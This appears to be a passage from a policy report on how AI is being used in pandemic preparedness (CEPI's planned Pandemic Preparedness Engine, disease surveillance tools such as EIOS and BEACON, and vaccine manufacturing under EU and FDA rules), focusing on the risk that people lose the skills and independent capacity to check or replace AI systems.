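CEPI wants to bring all these steps together in one AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. According to Wahome's *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, it would combine genetic surveillance, models of how diseases spread, vaccine design tools, results from laboratory and clinical studies, safety monitoring and submissions to regulators. It would assess whether a new pathogen could cause a pandemic and propose antigens within minutes, hours or days. Researchers could also use it to simulate manufacturing and find the fastest route to large-scale production.

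The Engine is meant to help get a vaccine ready within 100 days, the goal of the G7-backed 100 Days Mission. CEPI plans to make it "agentic", meaning the AI could plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Nobody depends on the Engine yet. CEPI leads the project with the University of Chicago and the European Vaccine Hub. Carter and Olsen, who work on its security and access rules, wrote in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, after a workshop in March 2026, that technical development "is just beginning". Some descriptions make the Engine sound finished. *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease* (Thomsen and Hatchett, 2026) describes it in the present tense, as using agentic AI to propose vaccine designs and shorten development "from months to days". Hatchett is CEPI's chief executive, and the article accompanied the project's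 launch at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. For now there is a set of separate AI projects, some of which will also produce data to train the Engine.

If CEPI builds the Engine as planned, people could find it harder to catch mistakes. Now, a scientist who reads the animal results can notice that a design has failed, whether a person or an AI produced it. If one system proposed the antigen, analysed the animal data and prepared the file for the regulator, people at every stage would be reviewing work from the same source. To catch a mistake, they would need the raw data and enough skill to analyse it themselves. Carter and Olsen also describe an autonomous AI agent that would monitor the system for risks, but its job would be to prevent misuse, not to detect vaccines that don't work.

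### Drafting trial protocols

CEPI and the health organisation PATH have tested existing AI tools on one task, writing the protocol for a clinical trial (Wairimu, 2026, *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*). A protocol sets out who can take part, what doses they get and when investigators must pause to review safety, as they did between dose groups in Seattle. CEPI and PATH invited companies to submit tools in December 2025 and received ten proposals. A committee scored these on technical performance, compliance with regulations, document quality, ease of use and readiness for use in practice. CEPI and PATH then gave the short-listed companies the same outbreak scenario and asked each for a draft protocol, a consent form and one other document.

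The reviewers found that several tools could speed up early drafting, but the drafts had gaps that still needed a lot of expert work. Wairimu gives no figures for time saved or errors made, and mentions no comparison with a protocol written without AI. CEPI and PATH are planning a pilot to measure the time savings.

For now, AI is assisting experts here. But the experts who found the gaps presumably learned to do so by writing protocols themselves. If AI writes the first drafts, junior staff may get less of this practice and so learn less, much like the software engineers who learned less about a code library when they had an AI assistant. A hospital could avoid this by having trainees draft some protocols before they see the AI's version, though this would take up some of the time the AI saves.

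### How a 100-day target could create dependence

In 2020, 327 days passed between the genetic sequence and the British authorisation, so meeting a 100-day target would mean cutting 227 days. Almost all of that saving would have to come from the later stages, because design took very little of the 327 days.

Design would take up more of the 100 days if the virus were less familiar. If it took three months, as it did for Lassa, only about ten days would be left for everything else. If it took three weeks, as it did for Junín, 79 days would be left. Both designs were made with AI, and CEPI gives no figure for how long they would have taken without it. A slow design stage would make the target impossible to meet for an unfamiliar virus, unless scientists had prepared in advance.

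Suppose planners come to count on AI designing an antigen in two days, and they book factory time and trial sites to match. A human team that needs three months might produce an equally good vaccine, but it would come too late for those bookings. Funders would then find it hard to justify paying for the team, its members would move to other work, and their skills would decline. If the AI became unavailable in the next pandemic, there would be no human team to take over.

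Funders would have good reason to prefer the faster route. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* (2026) cites an estimate that vaccines within 100 days could have saved more than 8 million lives during Covid-19. CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion for its 2027 to 2031 strategy, which centres on the 100-day goal, and Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI's regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* (2026) calls the Engine a critical piece of it. A government that also paid for a slower team would be spending money on something it hoped never to use.

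The loss of funding is still a prediction, though. No funder is known to have dropped a human team because it was too slow for a 100-day schedule. CEPI's strategy also includes funding for things people could use without AI, such as access to factories that could make 1 to 2 billion doses.

The world is also far from meeting the 100-day target. Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days start only once someone has detected and characterised the threat. By September 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). There was still no licensed vaccine against it. While responses take this long, a team that needs three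 months to produce a design is still useful. Before AI makes such teams look unnecessary, governments should decide whether to keep them.

### Does AI reduce laboratory work?

AI could also give people more practice at running experiments. If an AI system proposes a hundred antigens where a human team would have proposed five, people have more antigens to test to find out which ones work. CEPI's *Using AI to speed up vaccine development against Disease X* (2023) describes a consortium led by Houston Methodist that would design antigens for up to ten virus families and then test them in the laboratory.

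The best evidence on whether AI replaces experiments comes from AlphaFold, because it predicts protein structures that scientists used to find only by experiment. Its developers released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in July 2021. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental structures that researchers submitted to a public database between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate of submissions hardly changed. This suggests that scientists did not treat the predictions as a replacement for experiments. More than 60% of the submissions near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

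Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report the more striking result that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than others in the field. Their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, carried out the study with support from AlphaFold's developer, Google DeepMind, but describes the assessment as independent. A more serious problem is that scientists who were already productive may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and Hill and Stein cite a study that found this. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to account for such differences but accept that they cannot show AlphaFold caused the higher rate. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AlphaFold has not reduced laboratory work so far, but only weak evidence that it has increased it.

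But even if the number of experiments stays the same, scientists may stop practising some of the skills involved. To turn an X-ray pattern into a structure, they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. Without a usable starting structure, they need harder methods. Among proteins that resembled nothing already solved, the share that needed these methods fell by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's predictions became available, from a little over 50% to around 30%, often because AlphaFold supplied the starting structure. If AlphaFold disappeared, some younger scientists might have to learn methods they had never used, though they would also have more solved structures to start from.

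Hill and Stein caution that scientists may be continuing with experiments partly because they were trained to do them, and may do fewer as the predictions improve. The results also come from research on proteins in general and carry over only partly to vaccines. Testing many AI designs would keep laboratory staff in practice and preserve much of the capacity to check. It would do less to preserve the capacity to act, because someone can become very good at testing antigens without learning to design one.

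### Designs made in advance

A vaccine design remains usable after the AI that produced it is switched off. An antigen design is a sequence of building blocks, and a laboratory that can make proteins or mRNA can follow it without knowing how the AI arrived at it. Results from earlier tests also remain valid. CEPI and its partners are building a "vaccine library", which Houston Methodist says will include AI-generated designs that have passed laboratory tests. Boston University's *Virus Intelligence & Strategic Threat Assessment* adds that the library will hold prototype vaccines that scientists could adapt quickly. The best argument against the worry about vaccine design is that AI used this way increases independent capacity, because it gives people more to work with in an emergency than they would otherwise have.

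How well the library works depends on how closely the new virus resembles the ones in it. Endy says the H5N1 strain that causes a pandemic will probably differ from today's, so someone may have to change the design. CEPI says the library contains software and tools for designing antigens as well as information about viruses. If that software includes AI models that nobody can run in an emergency, people will have the old designs but will have to adapt them by hand.

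They would then need to know why each design worked. The Moderna team could reuse its MERS changes because earlier research had shown what those changes did. If an AI system altered forty building blocks and nobody found out which changes mattered, a scientist could copy the design but would struggle to adapt it. The library would be more useful in an emergency if it also recorded the purpose of each change, the designs that failed and the methods for testing designs.

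CEPI could test whether its records are good enough by giving a team everything it has on Junín and asking them to stabilise a related virus's antigen without AI. If the team managed it in a few weeks, losing AI would mean a delay. If they could not do it at all, the library without AI would protect people only against viruses close enough to those already in it.

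## What would be lost if AI read the outbreak data?

A library of vaccine designs is no use until someone notices that a disease is spreading and identifies its cause. This work passes through many people, most of whom never meet, and AI could take over some of it at almost every step.

### From a sick patient to an alert

Jay Varma, a physician who led infectious disease programmes for New York City, describes how disease surveillance usually works in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful*. A patient sees a doctor, who sends a specimen to a laboratory. If the laboratory finds a disease it must report by law, it tells the health agency, often still by fax or phone. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread through populations, then remove duplicate reports, correct errors and call patients to ask when they fell ill and what they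 were exposed to. Some laboratories also sequence the pathogen to see how it is changing, or test wastewater for infections that no doctor has seen.

This route works best for diseases that already have a test and are on the list. A new disease is more likely to appear first as something odd, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. Health agencies therefore also scan news reports, official websites and rumours, a practice they call event-based surveillance. Staff decide which items matter and check them with officials or local doctors, and field teams find cases and take samples.

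Varma suggests that AI could extract results from laboratory reports, match duplicates, detect when a laboratory has stopped reporting, interview patients and forecast cases. Much of this is clerical work that few epidemiologists would miss, but interviews can reveal facts that the questionnaire doesn't cover. Someone who calls thirty patients may hear that several went to the same wedding. If a chatbot asks only the listed questions, the epidemiologist will not hear about the wedding, and a trainee will not learn to listen for such things.

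Deciding which reports deserve attention takes even more judgement. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight trained staff at the Korean disease control agency did this from June to October 2023. They started with 99,945 articles, discarded the 97% that didn't meet their criteria, and checked the remaining 2,844 further, concluding that 425 described a possible threat to Korea. Kim and colleagues consider experienced people crucial to this work but suggest that advanced AI might help to remove irrelevant articles. If it did, staff would see only the articles it kept and could not tell which ones it had wrongly discarded.

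An agency could have someone read a random sample of the articles the AI discards. The Korean staff received about 650 articles a day, so a 5% sample would be about 33. If the AI wrongly discarded one article in a thousand, the reader would find about one such mistake a month and miss about twenty. That would be enough to estimate how good the filter is, but the reader would probably miss any particular important article.

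### The WHO platform and BEACON

The Korean staff were using Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), the WHO platform that picked up the report about Wuhan in 2019. More than 110 countries and around 30 organisations now use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. *Building the future of public health intelligence* explains that the platform already used machine learning to collect and analyse articles. A new version with more AI came out in autumn 2025, and EIOS (2025) told users in its November newsletter that the old version would close completely by the end of the year, so they can't go back to it if they dislike the new one.

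WHO's regional office for Africa has added an AI tool that highlights articles likely to contain a real alert (EIOS, 2025). Analysts can still read the articles it doesn't highlight if they have time, but the tool exists because they have too much to read.

BEACON, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network, hands more work to AI. It started at Boston University in April 2025. Most of its online reports come from HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that searches the internet every hour in 17 languages, according to Stanton (2025), in *BEACON Launches Today, Delivering AI-powered Global Disease Surveillance*. According to Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*, a language model then sifts the reports, translates them, assigns a threat level and writes a summary, and an expert decides whether to publish it. A year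 later, Kennedy (2026), in *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code*, described a different order, in which outbreak specialists verify a report and editors select it before the model drafts anything. The later order protects human judgement better, because the specialists investigate the outbreak before they see the model's text.

People still do much of the work at BEACON. In its first-year review, BEACON (2026) says that it published 2,169 reports and that analysts verify every signal, sometimes by talking to people in the region. Nearly half of what it publishes began with a tip from an analyst, a partner organisation or a member of the public. If the AI stopped working, the analysts would have to sort, translate and write first drafts themselves, which would be slow, but they would keep their contacts. Yang, Talaei and colleagues (*PandemIQ Llama*) adapted the language model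 from an existing one, Llama-3.1-8B. Anyone can download the adapted model, so another group could run a copy.

BEACON would be harder to replace as a check on other systems, because it shares information with them. It monitors WHO's public reports, and since November 2025 its own reports have gone into EIOS. An official who finds the same outbreak in both may think two sources have confirmed it when both got it from one newspaper article. CEPI is also paying up to $1 million to connect BEACON to a project that ranks viruses by risk, and Boston University says the rankings will help CEPI decide which vaccines to prepare. If BEACON overlooks an outbreak, a vaccine against that virus could therefore get lower priority.

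### Claims of early detection

Korean staff using EIOS detected eight events an average of 20 days before WHO published them, and EIOS promotes this as evidence that the platform finds threats early. But WHO may have known about some of these events for days or weeks while it checked them. Kim and colleagues also found that the Korean agency first learned of seven events from WHO. The results are from 2023, before the new version of the platform, and people chose the events.

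Boston University said at BEACON's launch that the whole process, from detecting a signal to reporting it, takes "a matter of minutes". That may be true of the software's part, but it seems unlikely to include a conversation with a doctor in another country. The university gave no comparison with analysts working without the model. Developers who claim early detection should also publish how many outbreaks their system missed and how many false alarms it raised, because a system could detect every outbreak early by flagging everything.

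### How well can people do with a short list?

*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a team would lose without an AI filter. It studied staff at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, who look for health threats abroad. Every weekday morning, one officer went through the new EIOS articles from 56 chosen sources, with no topic filter. The officer looked for events that were unusual, serious, likely to cross borders or restrict travel, or prominent in the German media. The team then discussed these events and decided which to report.

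For two weeks in July 2023, an evaluator also screened every article from a list of more than 1,000 sources. The officer's short list produced 1,138 articles, about 114 per working day, and the long list produced 35,546. The team reported 20 threats in that time. On the day of screening, the short list contained 15 of them and the long list contained 16. The long list was typically half a day faster. So a team that lost its AI filter could switch to a short list and still find most of what it finds now.

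This is encouraging, but two weeks and 20 threats are a small sample, and none was the start of a pandemic. The count also leaves out any threat that everyone missed. The short list worked because the staff knew which sources to put on it; they had read the same 56 by hand before switching to EIOS. A team that had only read what an AI system selected might not know which sources to choose.

The four threats missing from both lists came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early warning system and the team's own mailbox. Three of them later appeared in public sources. Software that scans the news can't replace these channels, because they depend on officials in one country alerting officials in another.

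The evaluation also found that only 35 of the 56 sources were still active in December 2023. EIOS listed five of the others as inactive. The remaining 16 had supplied nothing for at least four months, but EIOS had not listed them as inactive, and the team had no routine way to notice. An officer who visited the websites would probably have seen that a page was missing or out of date, but on a combined list, a broken source looks the same as a country with no outbreaks. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues recommend regular evaluations and contingency plans.

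### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an automated system that got an epidemic wrong. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, how many Americans were seeing a doctor with a flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collected these figures from doctors, but with a delay of one to two weeks. To build its statistical model, which was simple by today's standards, Google compared the 50 million most common searches with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best.

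In spring 2009 a new flu virus began to spread, and the model missed it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) estimated how far flu-like illness rose above its usual level for the time of year. Google's figures showed only 3% of the rise that doctors reported. Google then revised the model with data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. The revised version reproduced 94% of the rise, but it had been fitted to the same outbreak it was supposed to detect.

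The revised model later overestimated flu instead. At the peak of the 2012/13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits may have changed, and that the epidemics differed from the earlier ones in timing and in the ages of those affected.

People could see these errors only because doctors had kept sending their counts to the CDC. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that Google had built the model to predict the CDC's figures, so anyone could compare the two. If the CDC had stopped collecting the data in 2008 because Google's estimates were faster and cheaper, the spring of 2009 would have looked quiet on Google's chart and the winter of 2012/13 terrible.

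Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think critics have been too harsh. Some doctors report late, so the CDC's first figures for a week are incomplete, and officials have to act on those. Google's estimates were still less accurate than these early figures, with an average squared error about 2.5 times as large even when Kandula and Shaman left out 2012/13. But when they corrected Google's estimates using Google's and the CDC's figures from the preceding weeks, the error fell by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's early figures. Lazer and colleagues had also found that combining the two sources worked better than either alone.

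This is a good reason to use search data alongside doctors' reports, but the correction can't be made without those reports. Kandula and Shaman's data also start after the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, so we can't tell from their study whether the correction would have helped when the virus was new.

Modern AI can find more complicated patterns, but it still needs cases to learn from, and a new disease starts with very few. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* (Mendes, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean study in which AI models improved forecasts of chickenpox and scarlet fever but did less well for malaria, because too few cases were reported.

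An agency can check an AI forecast only while someone collects data that did not come from the AI. A good forecast can make that data look unnecessary. If a forecast matched the clinics' reports for five years, a finance ministry might reasonably ask why it was paying for both. No government is known to have stopped collecting data for this reason.

A surveillance system can collect some of this data as it works. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Greece used AI to decide which arriving travellers to test. Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues (2025) report in *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes* that the AI gave priority to travellers it rated high-risk and to those it knew little about. Testing the second group produced results that could improve later predictions. But travellers rated low-risk had no such priority, so mistakes about them could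 have lasted longer. Randomly testing a few people from every group would have helped to find these mistakes.

### Budget cuts in the United States

The United States has recently lost surveillance capacity for reasons that have little to do with AI. The CDC lost nearly 2,000 jobs in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance*. The White House proposed cutting the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, although Congress at that point favoured smaller cuts. The United States was also leaving WHO, and CDC staff lost access to their counterparts there. Washington State, the first state to set up an office for global disease surveillance, lost billions in federal funding, which badly affected that office. A CDC spokesperson said the agency was still focused on preventing and responding to disease threats.

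AI then filled some of the gaps. The health director of Massachusetts turned to BEACON for information that used to come from WHO and the CDC. Illinois relies on a weekly report from Brown University and on BlueDot, a company that uses AI to look for early signs of disease around the world. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs BEACON, warns that it cannot replace WHO's system, which monitors disease signals in 194 countries. One reason may be that a fifth of the threats in the German results came first through official channels.

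Scientific American does not report any official defending the cuts by saying that AI could do the work. Varma argues that AI gives agencies a chance to maintain their performance while their funding shrinks. A politician could use this argument to justify further cuts, though Varma is advising agencies on how to cope with cuts and does not recommend them.

The government cut the staff's jobs, and the states began using AI because the staff had gone, so deskilling can't explain these losses. Germany and Korea would be better places to look for an effect of AI, if their teams keep their staff while they adopt the new version of EIOS.

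The cuts make it more dangerous to rely on AI, whatever caused them. If BEACON had existed in 2024 and failed, Massachusetts could have turned to the CDC and WHO. The state now has less to fall back on. BEACON could also get worse, because it collects public health advisories and similar reports, and an agency with fewer staff will probably publish fewer of them. If a state gets by with AI for several years without a disaster, its officials may find it harder to argue for restoring the staff.

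### Places that never had the skill

Many health departments have no such skill to lose. Large agencies employ epidemiologists who estimate how many people are ill now and forecast how many will be ill soon, but Varma notes that most US county health departments have nobody who can do this. If such a county starts using AI forecasts and the AI later fails, the county will be no worse off than before it had them, unless it has given up something else in the meantime.

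The same is true of some laboratories. To find out which antibiotics will work against an infection, a technician grows the bacteria on a plate with small antibiotic discs and measures the clear zone around each disc, where the bacteria have not grown. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières found it easy to train technicians to run this test, but the technicians had trouble interpreting the results, mostly because there were no qualified microbiologists. The charity developed a free smartphone app, Antibiogo, that measures the zones with AI and applies the standard rules for interpreting them. Tornimbene and colleagues report that the technician still makes the final judgement and that the app works offline. The app does not replace any microbiologists in these places, and its results can be added to national surveillance of drug resistance.

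These tools help people do more with AI, but don't make them better at doing the work without it. A county that gets a decent forecast for free may never hire the epidemiologist it once hoped for, and a hospital with the app may feel less need to train a microbiologist. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A county that could never have afforded an epidemiologist has to choose between an AI forecast and no forecast, and the AI forecast is usually better as long as officials don't trust it blindly.

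People can check a forecast without knowing how to make one. A nurse who phones the county's hospitals every Monday and writes down how many flu patients they have admitted could tell within a few weeks whether the forecast was badly wrong.

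## What would be lost if AI ran the factories?

A pandemic response needs factories to make vaccines, and factories have used automatic control for far longer than surveillance teams have used AI. In the plants Bainbridge described in 1983, many operators already spent their shifts watching machines. A factory that adopts AI will therefore often replace older automatic controls, and what people could lose depends on the decisions they still make there.

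### From cells to vials

Most vaccines and all antibody drugs are biological products, which companies make with living cells or with molecules taken from them. A protein vaccine starts as a frozen vial of cells that carry the gene for the antigen. Operators thaw the cells, let them multiply in a flask, and move them into larger and larger vessels until there are enough for a bioreactor, a tank that can hold thousands of litres. There the cells make the protein, often for a week or two. An mRNA vaccine uses enzymes instead of cells at this stage. The enzymes copy the mRNA from a DNA template within hours, and operators then enclose it in tiny droplets of fat.

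The product is now mixed with nutrients, waste and debris. Operators run the liquid through filters and columns of material that holds the product while most impurities wash away. Machines then fill vials with the product in a space almost free of microbes. Heating the finished vials to sterilise them would destroy most of these products.

Each batch then has to pass tests. Laboratory staff check samples for identity, strength, purity and sterility, and the standard sterility test alone takes 14 days because microbes need time to grow. Quality staff read the batch record, which lists the ingredients, settings and readings, and investigate every deviation from the plan. In the European Union, an expert called the Qualified Person is legally responsible for the batch and decides whether to release it. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which covers computers in drug factories, lets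 software record that decision but allows only a Qualified Person to make it.

### Feeding a bioreactor

The bioreactor shows most clearly what AI could take over. The numbers in this example are invented, but the method is standard.

Suppose the oxygen in a 1,000-litre tank should stay at 40% of what the liquid can absorb from air. A sensor measures it every few seconds, and a controller adjusts the flow of gas. For each percentage point below 40, the controller adds 0.1 litres per minute, so a reading of 35% brings an extra 0.5 litres. As the cells multiply they use more oxygen, and with this rule alone the reading would settle below the target. The controller therefore also adds up past shortfalls: for every point that lasts a minute, it adds another 0.02 litres per minute. After ten minutes at 35%, this second part comes to 1 litre per minute (0.02 × 5 × 10). With e for the shortfall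 and t for time in minutes, the whole rule is:

extra flow = 0.1e + 0.02 ∫ e dt

Hardly anyone in a modern plant adjusts oxygen by hand from minute to minute, so using AI to do it would not cause people to lose that skill.

Sugar leaves more room for judgement. Suppose the target is 4 grams per litre and this morning's sample shows 3. The recipe is based on the cells using 3 grams per litre by tomorrow. An operator following a fixed rule would add enough sugar to cover both the shortfall and the expected use, which comes to 4 grams per litre, or 4 kilograms for the tank.

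A model trained on earlier batches might predict from this batch's growth that the cells will use 3.6 grams per litre, and recommend 4.6 kilograms. If the model only advises, the operator compares its figure with the recipe and decides. If the model controls the equipment, it sets the pump to 4.6 kilograms without her review. The model may well be right, since the recipe doesn't account for how fast this batch is growing.

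Now suppose the sugar meter reads 1 gram per litre too low. The cells already have enough sugar, but all three methods overfeed them by a kilogram. Many cells turn extra sugar into lactic acid, and another controller adds alkali to neutralise it. An experienced operator may notice that the alkali is running out sooner than usual and suspect the meter. She is more likely to notice if she decides on the feed every morning than if she hasn't had to think about it for a year. A good model might detect the pattern before she does, but only if it has learned the signs of a faulty meter.

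If the model became unavailable, the plant could go back to the fixed rule, which is ordinary software and part of its independent capacity, though the batch might yield less protein. Someone still has to choose the 40%, the 0.1 and the 3 grams, and a new vaccine may need different values. The wrong values can make the oxygen swing above and below its target until it harms the cells. The skill most worth keeping is therefore working out how to run a new process, which a plant needs most when a pandemic requires a new product.

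### Where factories use AI now

Companies seldom publish how they control their processes, and it is hard to find clear public examples of a trained model running licensed vaccine production by itself. Much of the evidence is about what companies plan to do. In a survey cited by European Pharmaceutical Review, 65% of respondents planned to invest within twelve months in AI for predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will break), and 61% in machine learning. These plans may lead only to pilots that never reach licensed production. The trade press still discusses how to move beyond pilots, as in Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* (GMP is good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) attributes slow adoption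 to uncertainty and the lack of rules specific to AI.

The best-documented uses of AI in working factories are in paperwork. An American drug manufacturer told inspectors that it had used AI to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that a company he advised in Europe built to judge how serious each deviation was. The tool proposed a risk level based on the incident report and the answers to a few follow-up questions, and the quality team then approved it.

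Each proposal looked reasonable. But when Bhandari and the company compared the sites during a periodic review, they saw that one site, which did packaging, had never had a deviation rated high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products. When it did not find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it scored the event low or medium, even though some of those deviations should have been scored high.

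This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows how people can lose the ability to check a tool's work even while reviewing all of it. The reviewers saw one report at a time and couldn't see the pattern from any single report. The company discovered it because someone compared several months of results. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site where it hasn't been trained.

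The case also suggests that an important part of the change AI brings is outside the bioreactor, in the handling of deviation reports. Quality staff learn what goes wrong in their factory by working through these reports. If AI classifies the reports and drafts the responses, a trainee may approve hundreds of them without ever working out a cause herself.

### What regulators allow

The current EU rules on computers date from 2011, before companies were thinking about machine learning in factories. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, proposed *Annex 22*, a draft that deals directly with AI. It covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Setting a bioreactor's feed would almost certainly count.

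For critical uses, the draft allows only trained models that are static and deterministic. A static model does not keep learning during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same answer to the same readings. This excludes generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots. Companies could still use generative AI for less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

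A company would have to test a model on data not used in its training, and the model would have to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Someone who knows the process would set the pass mark beforehand. Once the model is in use, the company would monitor whether new readings still resemble those it was tested on. This monitoring matters in a pandemic because a model trained on one vaccine's process may receive readings outside its tested range when used for another. The risk is smaller for mRNA vaccines, because the process changes little from one to the next.

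How much human review the draft requires depends on how thoroughly the model is tested. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records of the reviews. For the most critical work, that person may have to review every output. Bhandari calls this a trade, and suspects that companies will find it harder to show that a person reviews consistently than to test software. The draft seems to allow a static, fully tested model to run the sugar pump without anyone approving each change.

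These limits may loosen. The draft of Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reports that industry groups asked for language models to be allowed even in critical uses, given strong safeguards. Many commenters opposed banning particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. For a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate models that keep learning, and whether any critical decisions are ones for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). EMA had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft in autumn 2026.

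The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its general manufacturing rules to AI. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to the manufacturer with the AI-written procedures. In the letter, the FDA said that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, added that this must happen before anyone acts on the output, and that treating AI as a substitute for expert judgement is a violation.

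Taken literally, that would forbid a model to run the sugar pump by itself. A model that adjusted the feed once a minute would produce 1,440 outputs a day for a single tank, too many for a quality unit to approve each one before it took effect. But the letter was about documents, and the FDA may not intend to apply it to a control system. The National Law Review asks how much review the agency expects, and whether a more reliable tool would need less. The FDA's ten *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which the agency drew up with EMA, include "human-centric by design" but are too general to settle this.

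Both sets of rules exist to keep bad medicine from reaching patients. A factory that stops production whenever its AI fails would satisfy that aim. This may be right in ordinary times, but in a pandemic it would leave people without vaccine. The draft annex requires a company to know how well its people perform before a model replaces them. It does not require the company to measure them again five years later, though that would be useful.

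### Plants without experienced operators

Automation also makes medicines safer. People shed skin and bacteria even in protective clothing, so many manufacturers use machines in sealed cabinets to fill vials. People also make mistakes when they copy numbers. The 2025 draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the EU's computer rules, therefore recommends tested links between systems over retyping critical data by hand. Most of these gains come from sealed equipment and ordinary software, and a factory can have them without giving a trained model control of anything. AI might add an earlier warning that a batch is going wrong.

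For countries with few experienced operators, AI could make a bigger difference. According to CEPI's *Vaccine Manufacturing Facilities Network*, CEPI gives manufacturers, especially in the Global South, money and expertise in return for production capacity in emergencies. One of its partners, BioNTech, is building an mRNA plant in Kigali, Rwanda. At a CEPI summit in London, Trevor Mundel of the Gates Foundation argued that AI would spread expertise in vaccine production beyond wealthy places. Pharma Manufacturing reports that he imagines a system containing the accumulated knowledge of vaccine production, which people could download wherever they need it.

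CEPI's plans are more modest than having AI run a factory. Bruno Tricoire, who directs its work on chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC), wants to start with the easiest projects over the coming year, under the working name "CMC AI Engine". The uses discussed at the summit were improving processes, predicting when machines will need maintenance, assuring quality, and moving a production process from one factory to another. Tricoire said the tools must be deployable locally and work for poorer countries.

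A new plant in Kigali, like a county that never had an epidemiologist, would have no old skills to lose, so what matters is how much its first operators would learn. Experienced operators have some know-how, called tacit knowledge, that they gained by doing the work and that written instructions do not fully convey. An AI system trained on records can pass on what people recorded, but that may not include the fact that a certain pump sounds different a day before it fails. The system could also be wrong about the new plant, as the deviation tool was about the packaging site, and inexperienced staff would have trouble noticing.

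A supplier can't cut off a plant that runs its own copy of the model. If the plant rents the model over the internet, its pandemic preparedness depends partly on its contract. The draft revision of Annex 11 says that contracts with service providers should define an exit strategy through which the manufacturer keeps control of its data. A plant that kept its data but lost the model would have records of its past batches, but would have to decide how to run the next one without the model.

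### A plant that cannot go back

The designers of a new plant also decide whether its operators could run it manually. They can leave out hand-operated valves, displays next to the tanks, and ports for taking samples. They can also replace paper batch records with electronic ones and plan for a few people to supervise several production lines from another building. Each choice saves money or reduces errors. But even a retired expert who remembered every step could not run such a plant manually, because she would have no valves to turn and no display to show her the temperature. Training could restore lost skills, but the missing equipment would still have to be bought, installed and tested.

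People could easily do the work of some equipment. Suppose a tank has 50 sensors and the software records each of them once a minute, producing about a million readings over a two-week batch. If people wrote down every sensor's reading once an hour instead, they would make 16,800 entries, which would take about 47 hours in total at ten seconds each. The record would be far less detailed, but two people with clipboards could keep it, provided the sensors had readable displays and someone had prepared the forms.

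Staff are harder to replace at short notice. Keeping one post filled day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A plant that had cut its round-the-clock posts from ten to two would need about 34 more people to restore the other eight, and every other plant with the same failed system would be looking for such people too.

Regulators encourage companies to automate but also to prepare for computer failures. In its plan for revising the computer rules, PIC/S calls automation preferable to manual controls for keeping data trustworthy. A company could reasonably take this as a reason to abandon paper records, though the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* confirms that the revised chapter on documentation still covers paper records and mixtures of paper and digital. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, companies should also prepare for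 the breakdown of a critical computer system, for example with "a manual or alternative system", and document and test the arrangement.

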